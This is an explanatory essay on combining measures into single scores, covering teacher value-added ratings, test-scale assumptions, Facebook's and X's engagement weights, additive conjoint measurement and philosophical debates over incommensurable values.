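Checking for teachers' apparent effects on pupils' height can reveal noise, but it can't rule out that schools give some teachers pupils who are about to improve for other reasons. Randomly assigning pupils to teachers would be the ideal test. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, looked for something close to random assignment in 20 years of records on about 2.5 million children in a large city, later identified as New York.

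The researchers tested the ratings by looking at what happened to scores when teachers changed jobs. Suppose a school has four fourth-grade teachers, and an average teacher replaces one whose value-added is 0.2 standard deviations. The mean value-added of the fourth-grade staff falls by 0.05 standard deviations, so if the ratings are right, the next group of fourth-graders should score that much lower than the last. Few parents will move a child to another school because one teacher has left, so the two groups of children should otherwise be similar.

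Scores changed almost exactly as the ratings predicted. Chetty and colleagues define *forecast bias* as the share of a predicted difference that fails to appear. Their 2013 paper estimates it at 2.6 per cent, and they later put it at about 4 per cent. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for pupils' earlier scores removes most of the bias, which was more than 40 per cent in models without that control.

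A companion paper, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked the pupils to tax records. Having a teacher one standard deviation better for one year was associated with a rise of 0.82 percentage points in college attendance at age 20, from an average of 37 per cent, and with 1.3 per cent higher earnings at age 28. Surprisingly, these effects on adult life remained even though the effects on test scores faded quickly in later grades. Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would raise each class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $185,000 if the district has to identify the teacher from three years of noisy scores.

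The evidence on earnings is weaker than the evidence on test scores. The job-change method gave nearly the same result for college attendance as a simple comparison of pupils with similar records, but it was too imprecise to give a useful estimate for earnings. The earnings figure therefore comes only from the comparison of similar pupils, which assumes that no unrecorded advantage went along with having a better teacher. Chetty and colleagues call this a very strong assumption.

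### Rothstein's objection and the reply

The economist Jesse Rothstein repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina and got very similar results. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Comment* (Rothstein, 2017) also tested whether staff changes were as good as random. If they were, an improvement in this year's teachers should have no connection with how pupils scored last year. But for each one-unit rise in the average rating of a grade's teachers, the incoming pupils' earlier scores were 0.144 higher, so better-rated teachers seemed to be arriving along with better-prepared pupils.

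After adjusting for this and including classes whose teachers had no rating, Rothstein estimated the forecast bias at around 15 per cent. The estimated effects on later outcomes also shrank, and in the job-change analysis, no estimate that included controls differed significantly from zero.

Chetty and colleagues argue in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers: Reply to Rothstein* (2017) that Rothstein's check is faulty. Value-added ratings are built from past test scores, and the check can compare those ratings with some of the same scores. For example, a teacher who moves from third grade to fourth may have taught the same children the year before. If those children did well that year, their scores raise the teacher's rating and also count as the pupils' earlier scores in the check. When Chetty and colleagues left out teachers who had taught the same pupils the previous year, the connection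 between ratings and earlier scores in the New York data fell from 0.171 to 0.052 and was no longer statistically significant. They also simulated data in which their method was valid by construction, and Rothstein's check still rejected it.

The argument about missing ratings is harder to settle. In New York, 16 per cent of the teacher records had no rating, mostly because the teacher had taught for only a year or two. Chetty and colleagues excluded these records, while Rothstein estimated the missing ratings. Each side says the other's choice creates bias. Schools with no missing ratings showed no forecast bias in New York, North Carolina or Los Angeles, though Rothstein considers those estimates too imprecise to decide the matter. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), who supplied the Los Angeles data in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, side with Chetty and colleagues on both points.

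According to the reply, even Rothstein's figures imply that teachers account for at least 86 per cent of the differences in value-added. Whether the true figure is 86 or 96 per cent hardly matters for a policy that affects thousands of teachers. It matters more to the individual teacher, because forecasts that are right on average can still be wrong for every teacher. Suppose four teachers are all rated +2, and their true effects are +4, +3, +1 and 0. The average effect is +2, so the forecast bias is zero, but two of the teachers are rated too low and two too high.

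Chetty and colleagues agree that their method does not measure this second kind of error. Rothstein tried to infer it from the forecast bias and estimated that, at best, about a quarter of teachers with unusual classes would be misclassified, but the inference depends on untested assumptions. Teachers who specialise in struggling or gifted children are the most likely to be misclassified. Neither side's estimates show much about what happens when teachers know their jobs depend on the scores, since teaching to the test and cheating can weaken the link between scores and learning.

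### Whether a point is always a point

All of these studies treat test scores as an interval scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that if the scores do not form an interval scale, conclusions about who gained more depend on arbitrary choices of scale. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Getting Value Out of Value-Added* (2010), Ballou said that the question economists had neglected most was probably what tests measure and how.

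The table shows two classes over a year of learning to read. To keep it simple, all the pupils in a class are at the same stage. The four stages are recognising letters, reading words, reading sentences and reading a story.

| | Start of year | End of year | Gain if stages count 1, 2, 3, 4 | Gain if stages count 1, 2, 3, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | recognises letters | reads sentences | 2 | 2 |
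| Class B | reads sentences | reads a story | 1 | 3 |

Both sets of numbers put the stages in the right order, but Class A gained more under the first and Class B gained more under the second, even though what the children learned was the same in both cases. To choose between the two teachers, somebody has to decide whether the last stage is a bigger step than the previous two combined.

Value-added models reduce this problem by comparing pupils who started with similar scores. But many classes start at different levels, so the formula has to compare progress in different parts of the scale. Ballou found that methods using only the order of scores gave different value-added estimates for teachers, and asks whether analysts are confident enough in their scales to conclude that the estimates differ because the usual method is better.

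Measured gaps between groups can be just as sensitive to how far apart a test's scale places its scores. Earlier research had found that the gap in reading scores between Black and white children in the United States was modest at the start of kindergarten and grew sharply over the next few years. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) studied 11,414 children from a national survey in which the gap grew from 0.4 to about 0.75 standard deviations by the end of third grade. They then tried other spacings that kept the scores in the same order. From the order alone, they could conclude only that the gap grew by between 0 and 0.6 standard deviations. Most of the spacings they chose for predicting later test scores showed little growth in the gap up to first grade and significant growth by third grade, but one showed no growth at all.

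Percentile ranks avoid the choice of spacing but do not solve the problem. Bond and Lang describe a small example in which the two groups' ranks stay the same from one year to the next, while the gap in what the children know may have grown or shrunk, depending on how much each skill is worth.

Another option is to express test scores in the units of some other outcome. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for errors in the test scores, the gap between Black and white pupils was large in kindergarten and stayed roughly constant through grade 7. The findings on adult earnings support value-added models in a similar way, because dollars are equal units even if test points aren't. Those findings suggest that the ratings contain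 useful information, but not that the existing spacing of the scores is the best one.

### Equal units from a statistical model

Most large testing programmes don't simply count correct answers. They use *item response theory*, a family of models that estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a pupil of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *δ* correctly with probability

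> *P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two more raise it to 88 per cent. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the pupil's starting ability or the question. Some psychometricians, specialists who design and analyse mental tests, conclude from this that ability in this model has equal units.

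This is the same argument as the one about the rats, with ability and difficulty in place of hunger, reward and training. If the order of pupils' chances of getting each question right meets certain conditions, it determines the numbers for ability and difficulty, except for the zero point and the unit. One condition is that if Anna is more likely than Ben to get one question right, she must be more likely to get every question right. A test could fail this condition if Anna is better at fractions and Ben is better at geometry.

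But a model's fit to the answers does not establish the spacing. Frederic Lord, a founder of the theory, pointed out in 1975 that an analyst can stretch the ability scale in any way that keeps the order, change the shape of the curve to match, and fit the same answers equally well. The units are equal only in their effect on the odds, and may not be equal amounts of learning. Ballou quotes a 1986 paper by Yen, who doubted that such amounts exist, because a child learns the names of letters one day, their sounds another, and the meaning of groups of letters on a third.

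### Michell's charge against psychometrics

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of scale. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) argues that psychometrics rests on a hypothesis that psychometricians have never critically tested, namely that some psychological attributes are quantities. For Michell, an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts stand in ratios to one another, as lengths do. Whether mathematical ability meets this condition is a question of fact. It might have only an order, so that one pupil can be better than another but not by any definite amount.

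Leaving a hypothesis untested is a common fault in science. Michell calls psychometrics "pathological" because psychometricians have also hidden the fault from themselves, by defining measurement so loosely that any rule for assigning numbers counts. Michell's later paper *Thorndike's Credo* (2020) traces the underlying conviction to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who wrote in 1918 that "All that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured."

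Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that no scientist can test a hypothesis entirely by itself. An item response model assumes that ability is a quantity, along with several other things, and if the pupils' answers don't fit the model, one of these assumptions must be wrong. On this view, checking the model's fit tests the hypothesis together with the other assumptions. Michell answers in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already takes to be true, and that the charge was against psychometricians, not their models.

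In *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*, the philosopher Elina Vessonen gives a more conciliatory answer that divides the work between the two traditions. The representational theory states what must be true of an attribute before numbers can represent it, and psychometric methods can supply evidence for or against those conditions. This seems right, and it gives researchers a way to investigate Michell's complaint, but it doesn't help a school district that has already subtracted last year's scores from this year's. Lord's point also still applies, because a model can fit well even if its units aren't the ones that matter for judging a teacher.

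### From the models to the staffroom

In 2014 the American Statistical Association urged caution about value-added models, noting that they typically measure correlation and that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers. This is compatible with the finding by Chetty and colleagues that the spread of teacher effects in mathematics is about 0.14 standard deviations, or 2 per cent of the variation between pupils. An effect that is small compared with the other influences on a child's score can still be worth a lot of money when added up over a class of 30 pupils and their working lives.

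Houston used value-added scores more aggressively than most districts, including in decisions to dismiss teachers. A private company calculated the scores and kept its methods secret, so teachers could not check their own. Correcting one teacher's score could also change everyone else's, because the model rates teachers against one another. The teachers' union sued, and the district retained Friedman, one of Chetty's co-authors, as an expert witness. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim that they had been denied due process could go to trial.

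The judge rejected the separate argument that using the scores was irrational, and did not rule that they were wrong. A government may legally use a crude measure, but a person about to lose a job has a right to challenge the result. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of value-added scores the teachers could not verify.

The new evaluation systems do not seem to have raised achievement across the country. Joshua Bleiberg, Eric Brunner and colleagues compared states that introduced their reforms at different times. They found average effects close to zero and could rule out gains as small as 0.015 standard deviations. This is strong evidence about the reforms as states carried them out, but weaker evidence about value-added models, because the systems mixed test results with classroom observations and most continued to rate nearly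 all teachers as effective. Few districts tried to replace the worst 5 per cent of teachers, the policy whose gain Chetty and colleagues had calculated.

Washington, D.C., attached serious consequences to its ratings. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just above and just below the cut-off for a warning, and found that those who received one were more likely to leave, while those who stayed improved their ratings. The second finding is less impressive than the first because the teachers had been told to improve their ratings. Most teachers there taught grades or subjects without a suitable test, and their ratings relied mainly on classroom observation.

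Federal pressure to use test scores ended with the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which left teacher evaluation to the states. The National Council on Teacher Quality found that 43 states required some objective measure of pupils' progress in 2015, and 30 did in 2022. New York repealed its requirement in 2024 and gave districts several years to change over, so the old and new systems overlapped in 2025 and 2026. Texas, by contrast, expanded a programme in 2025 that pays more to teachers whom their districts rate highly for classroom practice and pupils' growth. Districts can choose how to measure growth, and a value-added model is one option.

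## Facebook's feed formula and the adding up of unlike actions

Most of the new teacher ratings combined test results with classroom observations, so somebody had to decide how much each should count. Facebook faced a similar decision in late 2017. It wanted a single number for how much worthwhile contact a post produced between people, and had to build it from likes, comments, reshares, messages and replies to invitations. The company called the result "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and from early 2018 used it to rank posts in the News Feed, the stream users see when they open the site.

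MSI is a test of the combination condition, that people can trade different goods off against each other at the rates the formula uses. Experiments can test whether every like and comment is a sound sign of something users value. Even if they all were, Facebook would still have needed to know how many likes are worth one comment.

### How many likes make a comment

Likes, comments and reshares had all fallen during 2017, and nobody at Facebook could fully explain why. The new formula was meant to reverse the fall. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz quotes an internal note of 21 December 2017 in which staff asked how to use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment "in a little over one month". The note is among the documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

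Staff relied on a survey and on experiments. They asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as contact between the resharer and the resharer's friends. Staff used the experiments, in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, to predict how many further posts people would write.

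| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Substantial" meant at least five different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz list event replies differently, with 5 points for answering an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A substantial comment from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points.

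The experiments could give the points a definite meaning. If a comment led its recipient to write 30 times as many extra posts as a like did, 30 to 1 would be the right ratio for predicting how much people post. Facebook had business reasons to care about that, but the ratio would not measure how much more meaningful a comment is than a like. The survey came closer to measuring this, yet the formula gave a plain reshare as many points as a reaction, although many respondents had said that reshares meant little to them. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

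The choice of weights can decide which post comes first. Suppose Facebook expects the following responses to two posts, all from people equally close to the author.

| | Photo of a new baby | Complaint about the town council |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 40 | 15 |
| "Love" reactions | 10 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 30 |
| Substantial comments | 4 | 3 |
| Score with "angry" at 5 points | 210 | 255 |
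| Score with "angry" at 1.5 points | 210 | 150 |

The complaint ranks first if an "angry" reaction is worth more than 3.5 points, and the baby post ranks first if the reaction is worth less. Facebook valued the reaction at 5 points and at 1.5 points at different times.

### What followed inside Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change in January 2018 as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz, citing a later internal note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

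In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. In India, relying on MSI reduced the number of people using the Android app each day, and by September Facebook was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. That November a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on the post were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

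BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Neither source is impartial, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party was estimating its own behaviour. Facebook's own analysis of clicks is better evidence that the formula rewarded anger, but it doesn't show how much angrier politics became. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

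The formula gave every reaction emoji the same 5 points. A Facebook employee pointed out in 2019 that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. The same year, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting. Facebook first cut the "angry" weight to 1.5 points and then, in the autumn of 2020, planned to cut it to zero. Staff had hesitated between zero and 0.5, and asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

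After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. This is good evidence that the earlier weight was too high, but it doesn't show that zero is the right weight. Facebook had also planned to change other weights and to stop counting deleted and one-character comments at about the same time, so the "angry" change may not explain all of the improvement.

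Reshares were harder to deal with, because reducing their influence threatened engagement. One part of the formula ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Facebook reduced this effect for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests in which the change reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed going further. She wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant that a proposal to correct the score would be judged by its effect on that same score.

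Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said the company had tested the formula three times before launch, at various strengths, and continually updated it in response to research and users' feedback. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such abuse.

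### X publishes its weights

Facebook's weights were leaked, but X, formerly Twitter, has published its own, starting in March 2023. In an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the system predicted how likely a user was to take each of several actions on a post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) interpreted the first list of weights to mean that a reply was worth 27 retweets. In the updated list printed in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, a reply was worth 13.5 retweets.

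In January 2026, X released new code that combined predictions of 15 actions in a weighted sum but left out the weights (PPC Land, 2026). X added the weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. By then the model was making about 60 predictions for each post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the August code, lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post.

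The weights multiply probabilities for one particular viewer, not counts of what other people have done. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, a 2 per cent chance of replying and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the three terms are 0.05, 0.10 and about −0.02, and the post scores about 0.13.

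The guide adds that the weights also allow for how common each action is, so that rare actions can affect the ranking. This makes the weights hard to interpret as measures of value. In an ordinary calculation of expected value, the probability already accounts for rarity, and the weight should measure only how good or bad the action would be, but X's weights seem to combine rarity and value.

The weights also change. Mick, who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 a like was worth 0.708, while copying a link still counted 20. In four months, a copied link had therefore gone from being worth 40 likes to about 28. The published code does not show whether X had learned something about the value of a like or had adjusted the number to improve some other result.

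### When a ranking can come from adding

Points can reproduce a ranking only if the ranking has a certain structure. In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey worked out the conditions for two factors, in a theory called *additive conjoint measurement*. As in the experiment on rats' hunger, reward and training, the numbers come from a ranking of combinations.

Write (*a*, *x*) for a post with comments at level *a* and likes at level *x*. Adding is justified if there are rules *f* and *g* that give numbers to the levels, such that

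> (*a*, *x*) ranks at least as high as (*b*, *y*) exactly when *f*(*a*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*y*).

The central requirement is *independence*. If *a* ranks above *b* when both come with the same level of likes, it must do so at every other level of likes, and the same must hold with the roles of likes and comments exchanged. With only two factors, the ranking also has to satisfy a condition called double cancellation:

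> if (*a*, *y*) ranks at least as high as (*b*, *x*), and (*b*, *z*) at least as high as (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) ranks at least as high as (*c*, *x*).

Every additive ranking meets this condition, because adding the two inequalities makes *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) cancel. Two technical conditions remain. The levels must vary finely enough for a change in one factor to offset a change in the other, and no difference can be infinitely large compared with another. If all the conditions hold, the ranking determines both sets of numbers, except for their zero points and a shared unit. The rates of exchange then come from the ranking, so nobody has to invent them.

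Comments can easily fail the independence requirement. In a friendly thread, more comments usually mean a better conversation. In a hostile one, they may mean more abuse. A user might therefore rank four threads like this, from best to worst:

1. friendly, many comments
2. friendly, few comments
3. hostile, few comments
4. hostile, many comments

The order of the first two threads requires *f*(many) to be greater than *f*(few), and the order of the last two requires the opposite, so no way of assigning points to comments can produce both orders. Subtracting a penalty for hostility doesn't help, because it lowers the scores of the third and fourth threads by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

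A milder dependence need not matter, because independence fails only when the order reverses. If hostility only halved the worth of each comment, many comments would still be better than few, whether or not the thread was hostile. The worth of a thread would be a product of two positive numbers, which becomes a sum when we take logarithms.

One repair is to give friendly comments a positive weight and hostile comments a negative one. Facebook did something similar when it separated "angry" from the other reactions. X has added labels for posts that seem to fish for replies, and according to its own description, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the rule is active, because the last switch is missing from the public code. Such repairs rely on a person or program being able to tell the two kinds of action apart. The same "haha" click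 is friendly under a joke but insulting under a serious post in Myanmar.

Facebook's formula also gave each substantial comment between the same two people the same number of points, so the hundredth counted as much as the first. Additivity does not require this, because the theory allows *f* to flatten out as comments accumulate. If a first reply means more to its recipient than a hundredth, a fixed 30 points overrates posts that are already popular.

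### What happens when the units change

Likes come in whole numbers, but time has no natural unit. Suppose somebody ranks two posts by adding the average time viewers spend on each post to its number of comments.

| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Comments | 2 | 5 |
| Sum, with time in minutes | 5 | 6 |
| Sum, with time in seconds | 182 | 65 |
| Product, with time in minutes | 6 | 5 |
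| Product, with time in seconds | 360 | 300 |

Post D has the larger sum when time is measured in minutes, but Post C does when it is measured in seconds. The product ranks C first in either unit, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies both products by 60.

Multiplying still involves a judgement about value. Doubling the viewing time counts exactly as much as doubling the comments, and a post without comments scores zero however long people look at it. Multiplying also requires ratio scales, because if the zero point were arbitrary, as it is for temperature in Celsius, moving it could change the order of the products.

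A weighted sum stays the same when a unit changes, as long as the weight is converted too. X gives 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing, which is the same as 0.24 points for each minute. Either way, 125 seconds of viewing add as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen. The unweighted sums in the table also imply an exchange rate between comments and viewing time, but it depends on the unit. A comment is worth a minute of viewing if time is measured in minutes, but only a second if it is measured in seconds.

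### An impossibility theorem about mixed scales

The problem looks worse when the measures being combined have different scale types. A platform might measure viewing time on a ratio scale but users' satisfaction only on an ordinal one. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which suggests that no sensible ranking can combine such measures.

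Suppose there are at least three options, and the dimensions on which people assess them fall into two or more groups. Each group has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and nobody can compare amounts across groups. A rule takes the numbers for every option on every dimension and produces a complete, transitive ranking. Khmelnitskaya's theorem implies that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

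- It works for any numbers the dimensions might assign.
- Options with the same numbers on every dimension rank equally.
- The ranking of two options depends only on their own numbers.
- An option that is better on every dimension is better overall.
- If one option is better than another, sufficiently small changes in either do not alter that.
- Legitimate renumbering of any group, such as a change of units, leaves the ranking unchanged.
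- No single group settles the whole ranking by itself.

The simplest case, with two dimensions, shows why. Each dimension is measured on a ratio scale with its own unit, and options can have positive or negative amounts of each. Changing the units can turn an option at (1, −1) into (0.001, −1,000), or any other pair with a positive first number and a negative second one, but it leaves an option at (0, 0) unchanged. If the ranking can't depend on the units, all such pairs must compare with (0, 0) in the same way.

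The pairs can't all be equal to (0, 0), because then they would be equal to one another, and (2, −1) is better than (1, −2) on both dimensions. Suppose they are all better than (0, 0). Then any gain on the first dimension, however small, outweighs any loss on the second. The condition about small changes also prevents the rule from using the second dimension to break ties, so the first dimension alone determines the ranking. If the pairs are all worse than (0, 0), the second dimension alone determines it, for the same reasons.

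Multiplying viewing time by comments avoids this problem only because neither can be negative. If negative amounts were possible, (−2, −3) would have a product of 6 and (−1, −1) a product of 1, so the option that is worse on both would rank higher.

Among several solutions, Hedden and Nebel consider allowing sudden jumps in the ranking, for example by giving one dimension absolute priority and using the others as tie-breakers, but they find this too extreme for most concepts. They prefer to reject the condition about renumbering, which they think confuses a change of units with a real change in the things being ranked. If the recorded length, width and height of every box double, the boxes may really be twice as large in each direction, or somebody may have switched from inches to half-inches. A ranking should clearly stay the same after a switch of units, but it is far less obvious that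 every ranking should stay the same after a real change. The two cases look identical in a framework that contains only numbers.

Their remedy is to rank options by quantities with units, such as 5 kilograms, instead of by bare numbers. A rule can then say that a comment is worth 40 seconds of viewing, and writing this as two-thirds of a minute doesn't change the ranking. It is fine for the ranking to change if people actually spend twice as long on every post. Without the condition about renumbering, many rules satisfy the remaining conditions.

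This shows that a rule for combining the dimensions can exist, but it does not supply a rate. Hedden and Nebel expect different concepts to need different rules and do not defend any particular one. In their example, they choose a numbering for the ordinal dimension and don't claim that the result is attractive. Someone who used their method to combine satisfaction ratings with viewing time would still have to justify the spacing of the ratings.

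### Whether different goods can be combined at all

Some philosophers doubt that a correct rate always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could be equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, as with the council's library and swimming pool. They do not seem equal either, because a slight improvement to one would not settle the choice. Raz calls two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they are not of equal value.

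Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks people can still compare them. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither artist is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

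Other philosophers explain such cases without a new relation. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, so for a range of legal careers it is neither true nor false that they are better than the musical one. Donald Regan holds that in every case either one option is better or the two are exactly equal, and that people may fail to see which. A single exact score describes the facts only on Regan's view. On the other views, it gives a definite answer where there is none, although someone who has to choose may still find that answer convenient.

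A more modest method would use a range of weights and rank one option above another only if it scores higher under all of them. If any weight from 0 to 5 were acceptable for an "angry" reaction, this method could not rank the baby photo against the complaint about the council. It could still rank many other pairs, such as two posts that differ only in their number of likes. A feed has to show something first, but its designers could order the undecided pairs by date or at random, without claiming that the post shown first is better.

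In *Dimensions of value* (2023), Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz defend the hope of finding general principles for how goods combine. They start from Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is better in one respect and at least as good in every other. Chang rejects this principle because adding pleasure to a life can unbalance it and make it worse. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it is a respect in its own right. Suppose two lives score 50 and 100 for pleasure and both score 50 for meaning. If balance counts as minus twice the gap between pleasure and meaning, the first life scores 0 for balance and the second scores −100. The second life is then worse in balance, so Strong Pareto doesn't imply that it is better overall.

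They treat other exceptions similarly. If a philosopher can have too much of some talent, the respect that matters is closeness to the ideal amount. If simplicity matters more for theories in physics than in ecology, there may be deeper virtues that count equally in both. Applied to the hostile thread, this suggests that the relevant respect for judging a post is something like good conversation, of which more is always better, rather than the number of comments.

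This is a sensible way to think about value, though a critic could object that adding a new respect for every exception makes the principle hard to refute. Adding respects also makes measurement harder. Facebook, for example, could count comments but had no count of good conversation. Strong Pareto ranks two posts only when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. It can't rank them when each is better in some respect, which is when a formula needs weights.

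### The argument from coherent preferences

A famous theorem seems to make these doubts irrelevant. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered someone who chooses between gambles, and proposed four conditions for those choices:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, prefers A to C.
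- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: a preference for A over B does not change if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

By the theorem, anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a single utility function. Their choices fix that function on an interval scale. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an outcome has utility 0.7 when the person is indifferent between getting it for sure and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

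Defenders of optimisation can therefore argue that anyone with coherent preferences has already combined every good into one number, whether or not they have written it down. This argument has some force, since a person whose preferences run in a circle might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. But that risk is a reason to accept transitivity, not completeness, which Raz denies in the case of the two careers.

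Even if Zuckerberg's preferences among possible News Feeds met all four conditions, the theorem would show only that a utility function exists for them. Each whole feed would have a utility, but it would not follow that a comment is worth 30 likes, or even that a feed's utility is a sum over separate actions. To find the function, Facebook's staff would have to ask Zuckerberg to choose between many gambles. The function only represents preferences he already has, so someone who doesn't yet know how to weigh a comment against a like can't learn it from the theorem.

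The result would also describe only one person. Each user could have a utility function, but a user's choices determine it only up to an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding the functions together would repeat the problem of adding minutes to seconds, because the choices don't give different users' functions a common unit.

### The case against a single number

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that optimising one number is not enough for algorithms that deal with people. They point out that any behaviour maximises some function, such as one that equals 1 for whatever happens and 0 for everything else. That function can't guide decisions, because nobody can write it down until the decisions have been made.

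They also doubt that real people meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In their version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, a person can have $1 billion for certain, or take a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 billion, a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Almost everyone takes the certain billion. When the same person is then offered an 11 per cent chance of $1 billion or a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion, almost everyone takes the chance of $2 billion. If *v*₀, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values of nothing, $1 billion and $2 billion, the first choice implies that 0.11*v*₁ is greater than 0.10*v*₂ + 0.01*v*₀. The second choice implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both.

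Kloumann and Tygert conclude that the theorem should have little bearing on ethics. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since people who make the Allais choices might be making a mistake they would correct on reflection. The Allais puzzle is a better objection to the claim that users already have utility functions for a platform to discover.

In another of their examples, a statistician estimates three or more unrelated averages from noisy data and judges the result by the total of the squared errors. Charles Stein and Willard James proved in 1961 that letting each estimate depend on the data for the others can lower the expected total. Kloumann and Tygert find it bizarre that unrelated data should help. The improvement is real if the total is what matters, but it comes from accepting larger expected errors in some estimates in exchange for smaller ones in others. Whether that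 trade is worthwhile depends on whether a smaller error in one quantity can make up for a larger error in another.

They accept that one number may be enough for a simple problem, such as steering a robot vacuum cleaner. For harder problems, they recommend setting boundaries and reacting quickly when something goes wrong. Their example is a doctor who looks at many test results and tries to bring each into a normal range, without calculating a total health score. The doctor still makes trade-offs, such as accepting worse blood fats to get blood pressure under control, but can make different ones for each patient.

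Feeds already combine the two methods. X ranks posts by a weighted sum and uses separate rules to decide whether a post may appear at all. Facebook's experience shows why the choice of method can matter for harmful posts. Facebook could halve the score of a post its software classified as bad, which was enough to push most such posts far down the feed. But according to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

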